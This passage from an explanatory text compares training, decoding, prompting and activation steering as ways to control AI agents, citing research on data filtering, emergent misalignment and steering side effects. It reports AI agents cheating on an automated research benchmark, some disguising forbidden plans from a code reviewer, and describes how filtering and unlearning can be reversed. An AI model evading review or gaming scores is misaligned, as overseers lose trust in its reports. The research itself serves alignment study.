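So the best model is the old one with its answers reweighted, and the formula doesn't require changing the model's weights to do this. Suppose that on one prompt the reference model gives an acceptable answer, with reward 1, 80% of the time and an unacceptable one, with reward 0, the other 20%. At $\beta = 0.5$, reweighting multiplies the acceptable answer's 0.8 by $e^2$, giving about 5.91, and leaves the other's 0.2 unchanged. The acceptable answer's probability is then $5.91/6.11$, or 96.7%. The developer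 could instead leave the model as it is, draw two answers and keep the one with the higher reward, which is called best-of-n sampling. This fails only if both answers are unacceptable, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$, nearly the same as the reweighted model.

On harder prompts the difference is obvious.

| Acceptable answers from the reference model | Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | Best of two |
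|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.7% | 96% |
| 50% | 88.1% | 75% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 36% |

Best-of-two can only choose between the two answers it draws, and on a hard prompt often neither is good. Drawing more answers helps, but as the number grows, the method moves towards maximizing the reward regardless of $\beta$, which is a problem if the reward is a poor measure of quality. Wang and colleagues describe a softer version that picks one of the drawn answers at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. On the easy prompt, it gives 92.2% with two answers and approaches the true optimum of 96.7% as the number of answers grows.

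Developers have to approximate because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer, and there are too many to enumerate. A trained model also only approximates the optimum, because it learns from a finite number of examples and may generalise badly to other prompts.

Decoding can apply the same reweighting one token at a time. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second model to estimate how good the finished answer will be. They use its estimate to adjust the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but only where the original model is unsure what comes next. With guidance on 20 to 40% of tokens, Qwen3 models without the usual post-training matched or beat the officially post-trained versions on most of the benchmarks. Llama 3 models without post-training caught up on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, apparently because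 they write less fluently than the post-trained versions. (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, multiply the reward by $\beta$ instead of dividing by it, so a high $\beta$ in their papers corresponds to a low one here.)

The reward model that judged the answers came from the same series as the one used to train the guide, so these scores may be biased in the guide's favor. Still, the experiment shows that decoding can reproduce a good part of what companies normally get by training. The guide has to run alongside the main model whenever the system is in use.

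### Prompts steer some tokens and leave others alone

An instruction in a prompt changes no weights, but it does change the activations of everything that follows. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this directly. They took a response that a model had produced under an instruction, ran it through the model again with and without that instruction, and subtracted the activations at each token:

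$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with instruction}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

By this definition, every prompt is a form of steering. A prompt would match a constant steering vector if all the differences $\Delta_i$ had the same direction and size.

In a small Llama model instructed to be sycophantic, the instruction strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others. Similar patterns appeared for other traits and models. Suppose an instruction to write at length shifts four tokens by 0, 0, 9 and 1 along the verbosity direction. A constant vector with the same average shifts all four by 2.5, so it changes two tokens that the instruction didn't affect and shifts the third much less than the instruction did.

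Heyman and Vandeputte then built a closer imitation, which keeps the single direction but calculates its strength at each token from that token's activation. Applied at every layer of the small Llama model, it reproduced the effect of a sycophancy prompt very closely. From the tenth layer onwards, its activations were closer to the original prompt's than those from a paraphrase of that prompt were. It worked less well for instructions about format. For several of these, training barely improved the imitation, which suggests that one direction was not enough. An instruction such as "include three sections" also contains a number, which a single direction for "sections" cannot represent.

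An extra word in a prompt affects later tokens because attention gives it some weight and passes on some of its information. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a developer can get exactly the same result by editing an existing token so that it attracts the right amount of attention and passes on the right information. The proof covers a single attention component with the rest of the context held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim that the match extends to a whole model. In their tests on OLMo 3 7B, longer prompts were generally harder to match.

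The comparison led them to try steering as briefly as a prompt does, by adding a vector only at the last token of the prompt or over five tokens starting there. This often kept most of the effect of steering throughout the response. In mathematics problems, it still influenced how the model formatted its final answer, after all the reasoning in between.

### What stays different when the outputs are the same

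Suppose the company in the example wants its agent to write longer explanations, and that all five methods in the table below produce the same outputs on its tests.

| Method | What a copy of the weights contains | How the company undoes it | What a record must include | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The change | Restores the old weights | Both versions of the weights and the training data | None |
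| Bias edit | The change | Subtracts $m \cdot v$ | The vector and its strength | Practically none |
| Steering hook | The original model | Stops adding the vector | The vector, its strength and when it was active | A small addition at each token |
| Best-of-two | The original model | Returns the first answer | Both answers and their rewards | A second answer and two scores |
| System prompt | The original model | Deletes the instruction | The prompt text | A longer input |

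The differences can be large even when the arithmetic is identical. Both systems start from a reference model whose answers are acceptable 80% of the time. Someone who copies their weights gets 96.7% acceptable answers from the ideally trained system, but only 80% from the one that relied on best-of-two sampling. A company that wants to protect other people from bad answers should therefore prefer the trained version.

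Undoing an edit also depends on what the company has kept. In the two-number example, subtracting $(3, 4)$ from the edited bias restores the original, but someone who has only the edited bias, $(3, 5)$, cannot tell which part came from steering. Removing a direction is harder to reverse, because many original matrices lead to the same edited one. Without a backup, even the developer who made that edit cannot recover the original matrix, though further training might bring the behaviour back. Switching off a hook halfway through a conversation may not undo its effect either, since the text the model has already written stays in the context.

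An auditor who compares the saved weights with an approved copy would find the bias edit, but would see only that some numbers had changed, not that the change made the model more verbose. The comparison wouldn't reveal the hook, so the auditor needs logs from the software that runs the model to find it.

Which method is cheaper depends mainly on how often people use the system. Best-of-two generates one extra answer per request, so if training costs as much as generating a million answers, best-of-two is cheaper for the first million requests and more expensive after that. The cost of scoring the answers would make it more expensive sooner. A small team with a few thousand requests would have little reason to train.

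Reweighting answers by reward can't fully enforce the customer-records rule, whether the company does it by training or by sampling. Suppose the model asks to upload records in one task out of 1,000, and the developer gives those answers a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the rate at the optimum is about one in 7,400 with either method. A lower $\beta$ reduces it further, but the rate stays above zero as long as the rewards are finite and $\beta$ is above zero, so the company still needs its firewall.

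## Training: changing the weights

Every training method repeats one small operation many times. Software measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants, calculates how each weight contributed to the difference, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The methods differ in what the developer supplies, which can be sample answers, comparisons between answers, or scores.

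### How examples, comparisons and scores change a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Training raises the probability of each token in those answers. Take the vocabulary of three tokens from earlier, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and suppose the demonstration contains the third token. Training tries to reduce the loss $-\log p_3$, whose slope with respect to the three logits is

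$$(p_1,\; p_2,\; p_3 - 1) = (0.67,\; 0.24,\; -0.91)$$

A step of size 1 against this slope changes the logits to 1.33, 0.76 and 0.91, which raises the third token's probability from 9% to about 30%.

In practice, training can't change a model's logits for one prompt alone, because it changes weights that every other prompt also uses. A few thousand demonstrations can therefore improve the model's answers to requests nobody thought of, but they can also change answers the developer wanted to leave alone.

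People often find it easier to judge answers than to write them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human evaluators rate a model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common approach. Usually a separate reward model first learns to predict the evaluators' choices. It gives each answer a reward $r$, and the probability that an evaluator prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The developer then trains the main model to maximise this reward, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

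Direct preference optimization skips the reward model. By the exact solution in the previous section, the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for both answers. That term cancels, which leaves

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

Suppose both answers start with a probability of 20%, and training moves $A$ to 40% and $B$ to 10%. At $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives a 67% chance that evaluators prefer $A$. If they prefer $A$ more often than that, training pushes the two probabilities further apart.

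Reinforcement learning can also work without human judgements, if a program scores the model's attempts at a task. The company in the example could run its agent on simulated bug reports and give no reward whenever customer records left the simulated network. But this penalizes only the uploads that happen during training. If the agent attempts an upload in one of every 1,000 tasks on average, there is a 61% chance that 500 practice tasks will include no attempts. Developers therefore also use adversarial training, in which they write attacks that provoke a failure and train the model to resist them.

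### Suppressing a behaviour and removing the capability

Training a model to refuse a task mostly changes what it tends to do, not what it can do. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, treats limiting a model's abilities as a separate kind of measure. The difference is one of degree, and a practical test is to measure how much further training is needed to restore the capability. "Unlearning" methods try to delete knowledge from a finished model, but Bengio and colleagues cite work that reversed them with fewer than 100 examples.

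Filtering acts earlier, by removing documents on a subject before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. This can prevent the model from learning the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and tested for that knowledge with harmless proxy questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-option test, so they used versions that are harder to guess.

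The strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A variant sent flagged documents from the final stage of training to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

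O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations that a harmful subject produces. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject.

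In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing with suitable data already at hand. Getting the data may be the bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald and colleagues got a similar result with models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Withholding viral proteins from training made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins, but $47 to $79 of computing restored the lost performance even in the largest model.

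Finer filters and active suppression work better than document filtering alone, though this has been shown only in small models so far. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model could match their largest model on medicine with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also, every 50 steps of pretraining, updated the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. Bringing their 1-billion-parameter model to the unfiltered model's level then took 2.09 million tokens of medical articles, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Even 2.09 million is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

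Filtering training data seems to work for facts and much less well for conduct. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be abusive or compliant without knowing anything in particular. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the biology questions when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the passage and retrained the model.

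Both limits rule out filtering as a way to enforce the customer-records rule. An agent that can download a package can already use a network, and the records reach it through the prompt.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change much more than the developer intended. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues discovered that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after it was fine-tuned on insecure code. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

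Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. After fine-tuning, they gave each model 44 test questions and looked for answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, so misalignment can arise even without bad examples to copy.

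Fine-tuning can have a large effect on a model's behavior. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

A leading explanation for why fine-tuning on bad answers causes broad misalignment is that it strengthens representations of malicious characters that the model learned during pretraining. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of such directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7%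 to zero, while removing them from the weight updates left it at 26.6%. Changing activations during training can therefore affect what the model learns.

It is less clear how often ordinary training causes the problem, because most of the experiments used synthetic data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues saw broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause broad misalignment, while synthetic questions and answers derived from the same documents did.

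The evidence on repair is also uncertain. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 200 benign examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

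*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy. If the company fine-tunes its agent on its own code, flaws included, it should therefore retest the customer-records rule afterwards, even though none of the training examples mention customers.

### AI agents that search for training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for better ways to train other models. The agents tried to reduce ten failures in small open models: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, concealing uncertainty, and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

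Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. It combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

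For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For the seven failures on which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. However, the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison mainly shows the value of cheap repetition, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

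The improvements were far from complete. In two side experiments on sycophancy, the runs with the full set-up closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. The result was more striking for a much larger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained this model with around 2,400 examples, and it reached 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

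Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its code. None of these attempts became a reported result.

The approach needs a failure that someone can already measure, and training against a single benchmark did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive extensive later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an encouraging result, with 84% of the safety gains in its agents surviving later training for helpfulness. Other fine-tuning can still weaken refusals.

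### The case for training, and its weak points

The first argument for training is that every request uses the weights, so a trained tendency can affect situations for which nobody wrote a rule. But the training data cover only some situations, and the tendency may have the wrong effect in others. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They used simulated drones and a Llama model that handled customer records. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

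Slutzky and colleagues think part of the difficulty is inherent in safety. If a drone is sent to two points a metre apart, the direct routes are almost identical, but the safe ones may pass on opposite sides of an obstacle. When a small change in the task requires a large change in behaviour, an agent needs more examples to learn the pattern. They prove a version of this for simple linear control systems, where the best safe controller can vary far more sharply from task to task than the best unsafe one, but the proof doesn't extend to language models. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found did generalise to new benchmarks for known failures, though this is probably a smaller step than generalising to a new task.

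Trained behaviour also stays with the weights, so a developer who builds a new product around the model inherits it, though it may change under the new product's scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that most alignment training compares short text answers, whereas an agent works through long inputs, uses tools, and acts over many steps. They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that models that comply fully with safety rules in text may behave in high-risk ways once they have tools.

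*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how scaffolds affect safety scores in 60,112 scored evaluations of six models. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average score by only 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Its effect varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

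Some of the 7.3 points may be a measurement artifact, because the third scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options. The tests also consisted of questions about bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, so they didn't measure whether a model would take a harmful action. The small averages are therefore weak evidence that trained safety carries over to agents with tools. The company has an easier problem than most, because it can train and test its agent in the one scaffold it uses. A developer who sells access to a model can't anticipate every scaffold that customers will build.

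The third argument is that fine-tuning adds no cost per request, but the developer pays for the training up front. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost roughly $11,500 at the $4 per processor-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Filtering also requires pretraining a new model, so it can't repair an existing one. Even with cheaper methods, the developer has to repeat the training and testing for each new model.

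Perhaps the best argument for training is that it can convey aims nobody knows how to write down. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to send an error log to a supplier. Whether the log counts as customer records depends on whether someone could identify a customer from it, which can't be determined with a list of forbidden words. Examples can teach the distinction, and Slutzky and colleagues say developers train from demonstrations partly because safety criteria are hard to write.

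However, nobody can then read the rule back out of the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that researchers don't yet understand the inside of models well enough to assess safety rigorously from it. The training data aren't a reliable guide either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed any containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, although the remaining numbers looked harmless. The company can test how its agent handles a thousand error logs, but it still won't know the exact rule the agent follows.

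### Hosted and downloadable models

Training scores differently on the four criteria depending on whether the developer keeps the weights.

| Criterion | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Good near the training data, uncertain in new tasks and scaffolds | The same at release, but other people choose the scaffold and any further training |
| Bypassability | Users can't change the weights, but may find prompts that defeat the training | Anyone with a copy can retrain it; filtering makes this harder |
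| Auditability | Outsiders rely on tests and on the developer's records | Outsiders can examine the weights, but can't read the rule from them |
| Cost | Mostly before release; a repaired model can replace the old one for everyone | Mostly before release; repairs don't reach existing copies |

For a hosted model, the choice between suppressing and removing a capability depends partly on who needs it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter out dangerous knowledge and then give trusted users access to it through a database. This approach would rely on the model's ability to use information in the prompt, which is a weakness in a downloadable model.

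A developer has fewer alternatives to training when the model is downloadable. Whoever runs the model can delete a classifier or rewrite the system prompt in minutes, whereas undoing good filtering of the training data takes data, some skill and a modest amount of money. That will stop only some people, and the developer can't recall the copies if it misjudged who would be stopped.

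## Activation edits: changing the model's internal state as it runs

A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour without retraining it can edit its activations as it runs, usually by adding a steering vector.

### Computing and applying a steering vector

Suppose the company in the example wants its coding agent to admit more often that it is unsure what causes a bug. The developer first collects contrasting answers to the same questions, some candid and some overconfident, for example by giving the model opposite instructions. The developer then runs the answers through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

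$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h^+_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_-} h^-_i$$

Here $h^+_i$ is the activation for the $i$-th candid answer, often averaged over its tokens, and $h^-_i$ is the same for the $i$-th overconfident answer. While the agent runs, the hook replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The candid answers give $(4, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$, which average $(3, 2)$, and the overconfident ones give $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, which average $(1, 1)$. The steering vector is the difference between the averages, $(2, 1)$. Adding it at $\alpha = 0.5$ changes an activation of $(1, 3)$ to $(2, 3.5)$. Averaging cancels differences that vary from one answer to the next, such as which bug the answer is about, but not systematic ones. If the candid answers were also longer, the vector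 would probably lengthen the agent's answers too.

The developer also has to choose a layer, usually one near the middle of the model. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that gave reliable control and picked one near the centre of that range, such as layer 16 of 34 in a small Gemma 3 model. They edited the activations at every token of the prompt and the answer, although Zhu and Zhu's results suggest that editing a few tokens at the end of the prompt is often enough.

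The strength of an activation edit is the hardest setting to get right. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied it for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As the strength rose, the typical behaviour became more pronounced, peaked, and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and less relevant. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered models that were writing summaries. At high strengths, the models made up facts that suited the steering target, such as happy events that were not in the article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target.

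### Variations on the recipe

In conditional steering, the hook adds the vector only under certain conditions. In one version, Braun and colleagues skipped any token whose activation already lay further along the line between the two averages than the typical positive example. This damaged the summaries less but also weakened control over them.

Learned interventions find the edit by training instead of averaging. The model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the edit until the model gives a high probability to sample answers that show the behaviour. The edit can be a single vector or a small function of the activation, like the ones Adila and colleagues used to approach the performance of full fine-tuning. HyperSteer trains a separate network that produces a vector from a written description of the target behaviour.

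With a sparse autoencoder, the developer doesn't need contrasting examples. Each feature has its own direction and usually a label written by a language model. The developer finds a feature with a suitable label and adds its direction to the model's activations. How well this works is limited by how accurately the label describes the feature.

### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) is a benchmark that compared these methods with asking the model for the behaviour. It used 500 concepts from autoencoder labels for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean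 of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero gives zero.

| Method | What it changes | 2B model, layer 10 | 9B model, layer 20 | Average of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Input text | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT, a learned edit | Activations | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, one learned direction | Activations | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
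| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Prompting clearly did best on the larger model, followed by LoReFT and then LoRA. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it is an activation edit by location, since it leaves the weights frozen and edits activations. Vectors computed as a simple difference of averages did badly at steering but were among the best at detecting whether a text contained the concept, so a direction that detects a behaviour is not necessarily a good way to control it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a similar result for personality traits.

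AxBench checked few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, which tests 23 methods on the same two models with 15 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure side effects, including changes in general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. No activation method made the models express the target concept more than prompting did without also causing more side effects on average.

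Steering could still be useful despite that result, because some methods got more of the concept into the answers than a prompt could. The table shows gains and losses on the judge's two-point scale for the smaller model on English requests. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
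|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

In other languages, the difference of averages produced the concept about as often as in English, but its loss of fluency was 0.58, compared with 0.26 in English. A developer who tested only for the target behaviour would miss this increase.

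An average of eleven metrics depends on how much weight each one gets, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. When the weightings were drawn uniformly, prompting remained unbeaten in over 99.8% of them. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, prompting remained unbeaten in 89% of weightings for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Steering may therefore suit a developer who cares about only one or two kinds of side effect.

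Both benchmarks have limits. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and both models tested are much smaller than current frontier models. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also a small model. Wu and colleagues found that its scores correlated with people's at 0.58, about the same as people's scores correlated with each other's (0.57), but both correlations show only moderate agreement. Yang and colleagues applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20, although AxBench had found that the difference of averages worked much better at layer 10 on the smaller model. Every concept also came with a written description, which favors prompting.

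Results also depend on the task. Braun and colleagues compared steering with prompting for controlling the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries, using 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, and the two were about equal in large ones, though prompting did less damage to the text. Combining them worked best. In a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment as far as steering alone at about 1.5.

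### Forecasting side effects

Side effects arise partly because the directions for different behaviours overlap. For example, adding five times the vector $(1, 0)$ to an activation also raises its component along another feature, $(0.6, 0.8)$, by an unintended 3. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage as the average squared change of this kind over all features except the target. In a Qwen model, more collateral damage went with lower accuracy on each of six benchmarks. The paper's method chooses an edit that disturbs other features less, and it adds 0.9 to 4% overhead when running the model.

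A developer also needs to know which behaviours an edit will change. In August 2026, Ong and colleagues measured this for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a steering vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their target behaviour. They then generated answers with each vector at five strengths and had a judge score every answer for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. On average, a vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Much of this change followed one pattern, in which steering made answers more elaborate or more terse.

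Developers often use the cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, to predict side effects, but it predicts them poorly. Even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, while side effects can depend on which vector is applied. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Low similarity to the refusal direction was not evidence that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

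Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only ordinary outputs, without any steering. They first fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations a few layers later from those at the steered layer. They then trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$, which estimates from the later activations how strongly a text shows that behaviour. The forecast for steering behaviour $i$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i)$$

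Suppose the vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $W$ maps them to $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Suppose also that the probe for thoroughness is $(1, -2)$ and the probe for uncertainty is $(1, 1)$. Steering towards thoroughness is then predicted to change uncertainty by $+1$, while steering towards uncertainty is predicted to change thoroughness by $-1$. The cosine similarity between the two original vectors is zero, which predicts no effect in either direction. The forecast can differ by direction because it uses a vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the affected one.

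Among the top tenth of predicted side effects, the forecast was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less accurate about the size of an effect, which depends mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour is to steering in general. The scores are also uncertain. A second language model's scores closely matched the judge's, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 prominent behaviours. For now, the forecast is best used to decide what to test first.

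### Traits are easier to steer than knowledge

Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting across five kinds of behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of them.

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
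| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it seems unable to supply the facts needed to play a particular person. The distance between the contrasting examples did not predict which behaviours a vector would work for (the correlation was −0.05).

Steering may also add little because the model already shows the behaviour strongly. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, steerable if it started lower and steering raised it by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, and intractable if steering hardly worked. Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and one intractable one. For gpt-oss-20b, the steering recipe failed on "evil"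 because the model refused to write the positive examples.

All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or collaborative, were natural in both models. Of 17 traits for talking to patients, a psychologist had marked ten as undesirable, and steering raised all ten. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly moves a model away from what training has made normal. They also found that two steerable traits can interfere with each other so badly that neither appears, though this never happened when one of the pair was natural.

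For the company, steering therefore looks more useful for changing the agent's tone than for making it a better agent, although Zeng and colleagues tested the models on single questions rather than real tasks. Steering looks least useful for enforcing the customer-records rule. Whether an upload breaks that rule depends on the file's contents and destination, and a single direction is unlikely to represent both.

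### Keeping a model in character

Some activation edits are meant to preserve a model's usual behaviour. *VSPO* (2026) describes earlier work that used persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, to detect changes in a model's personality and counteract them during or after training.

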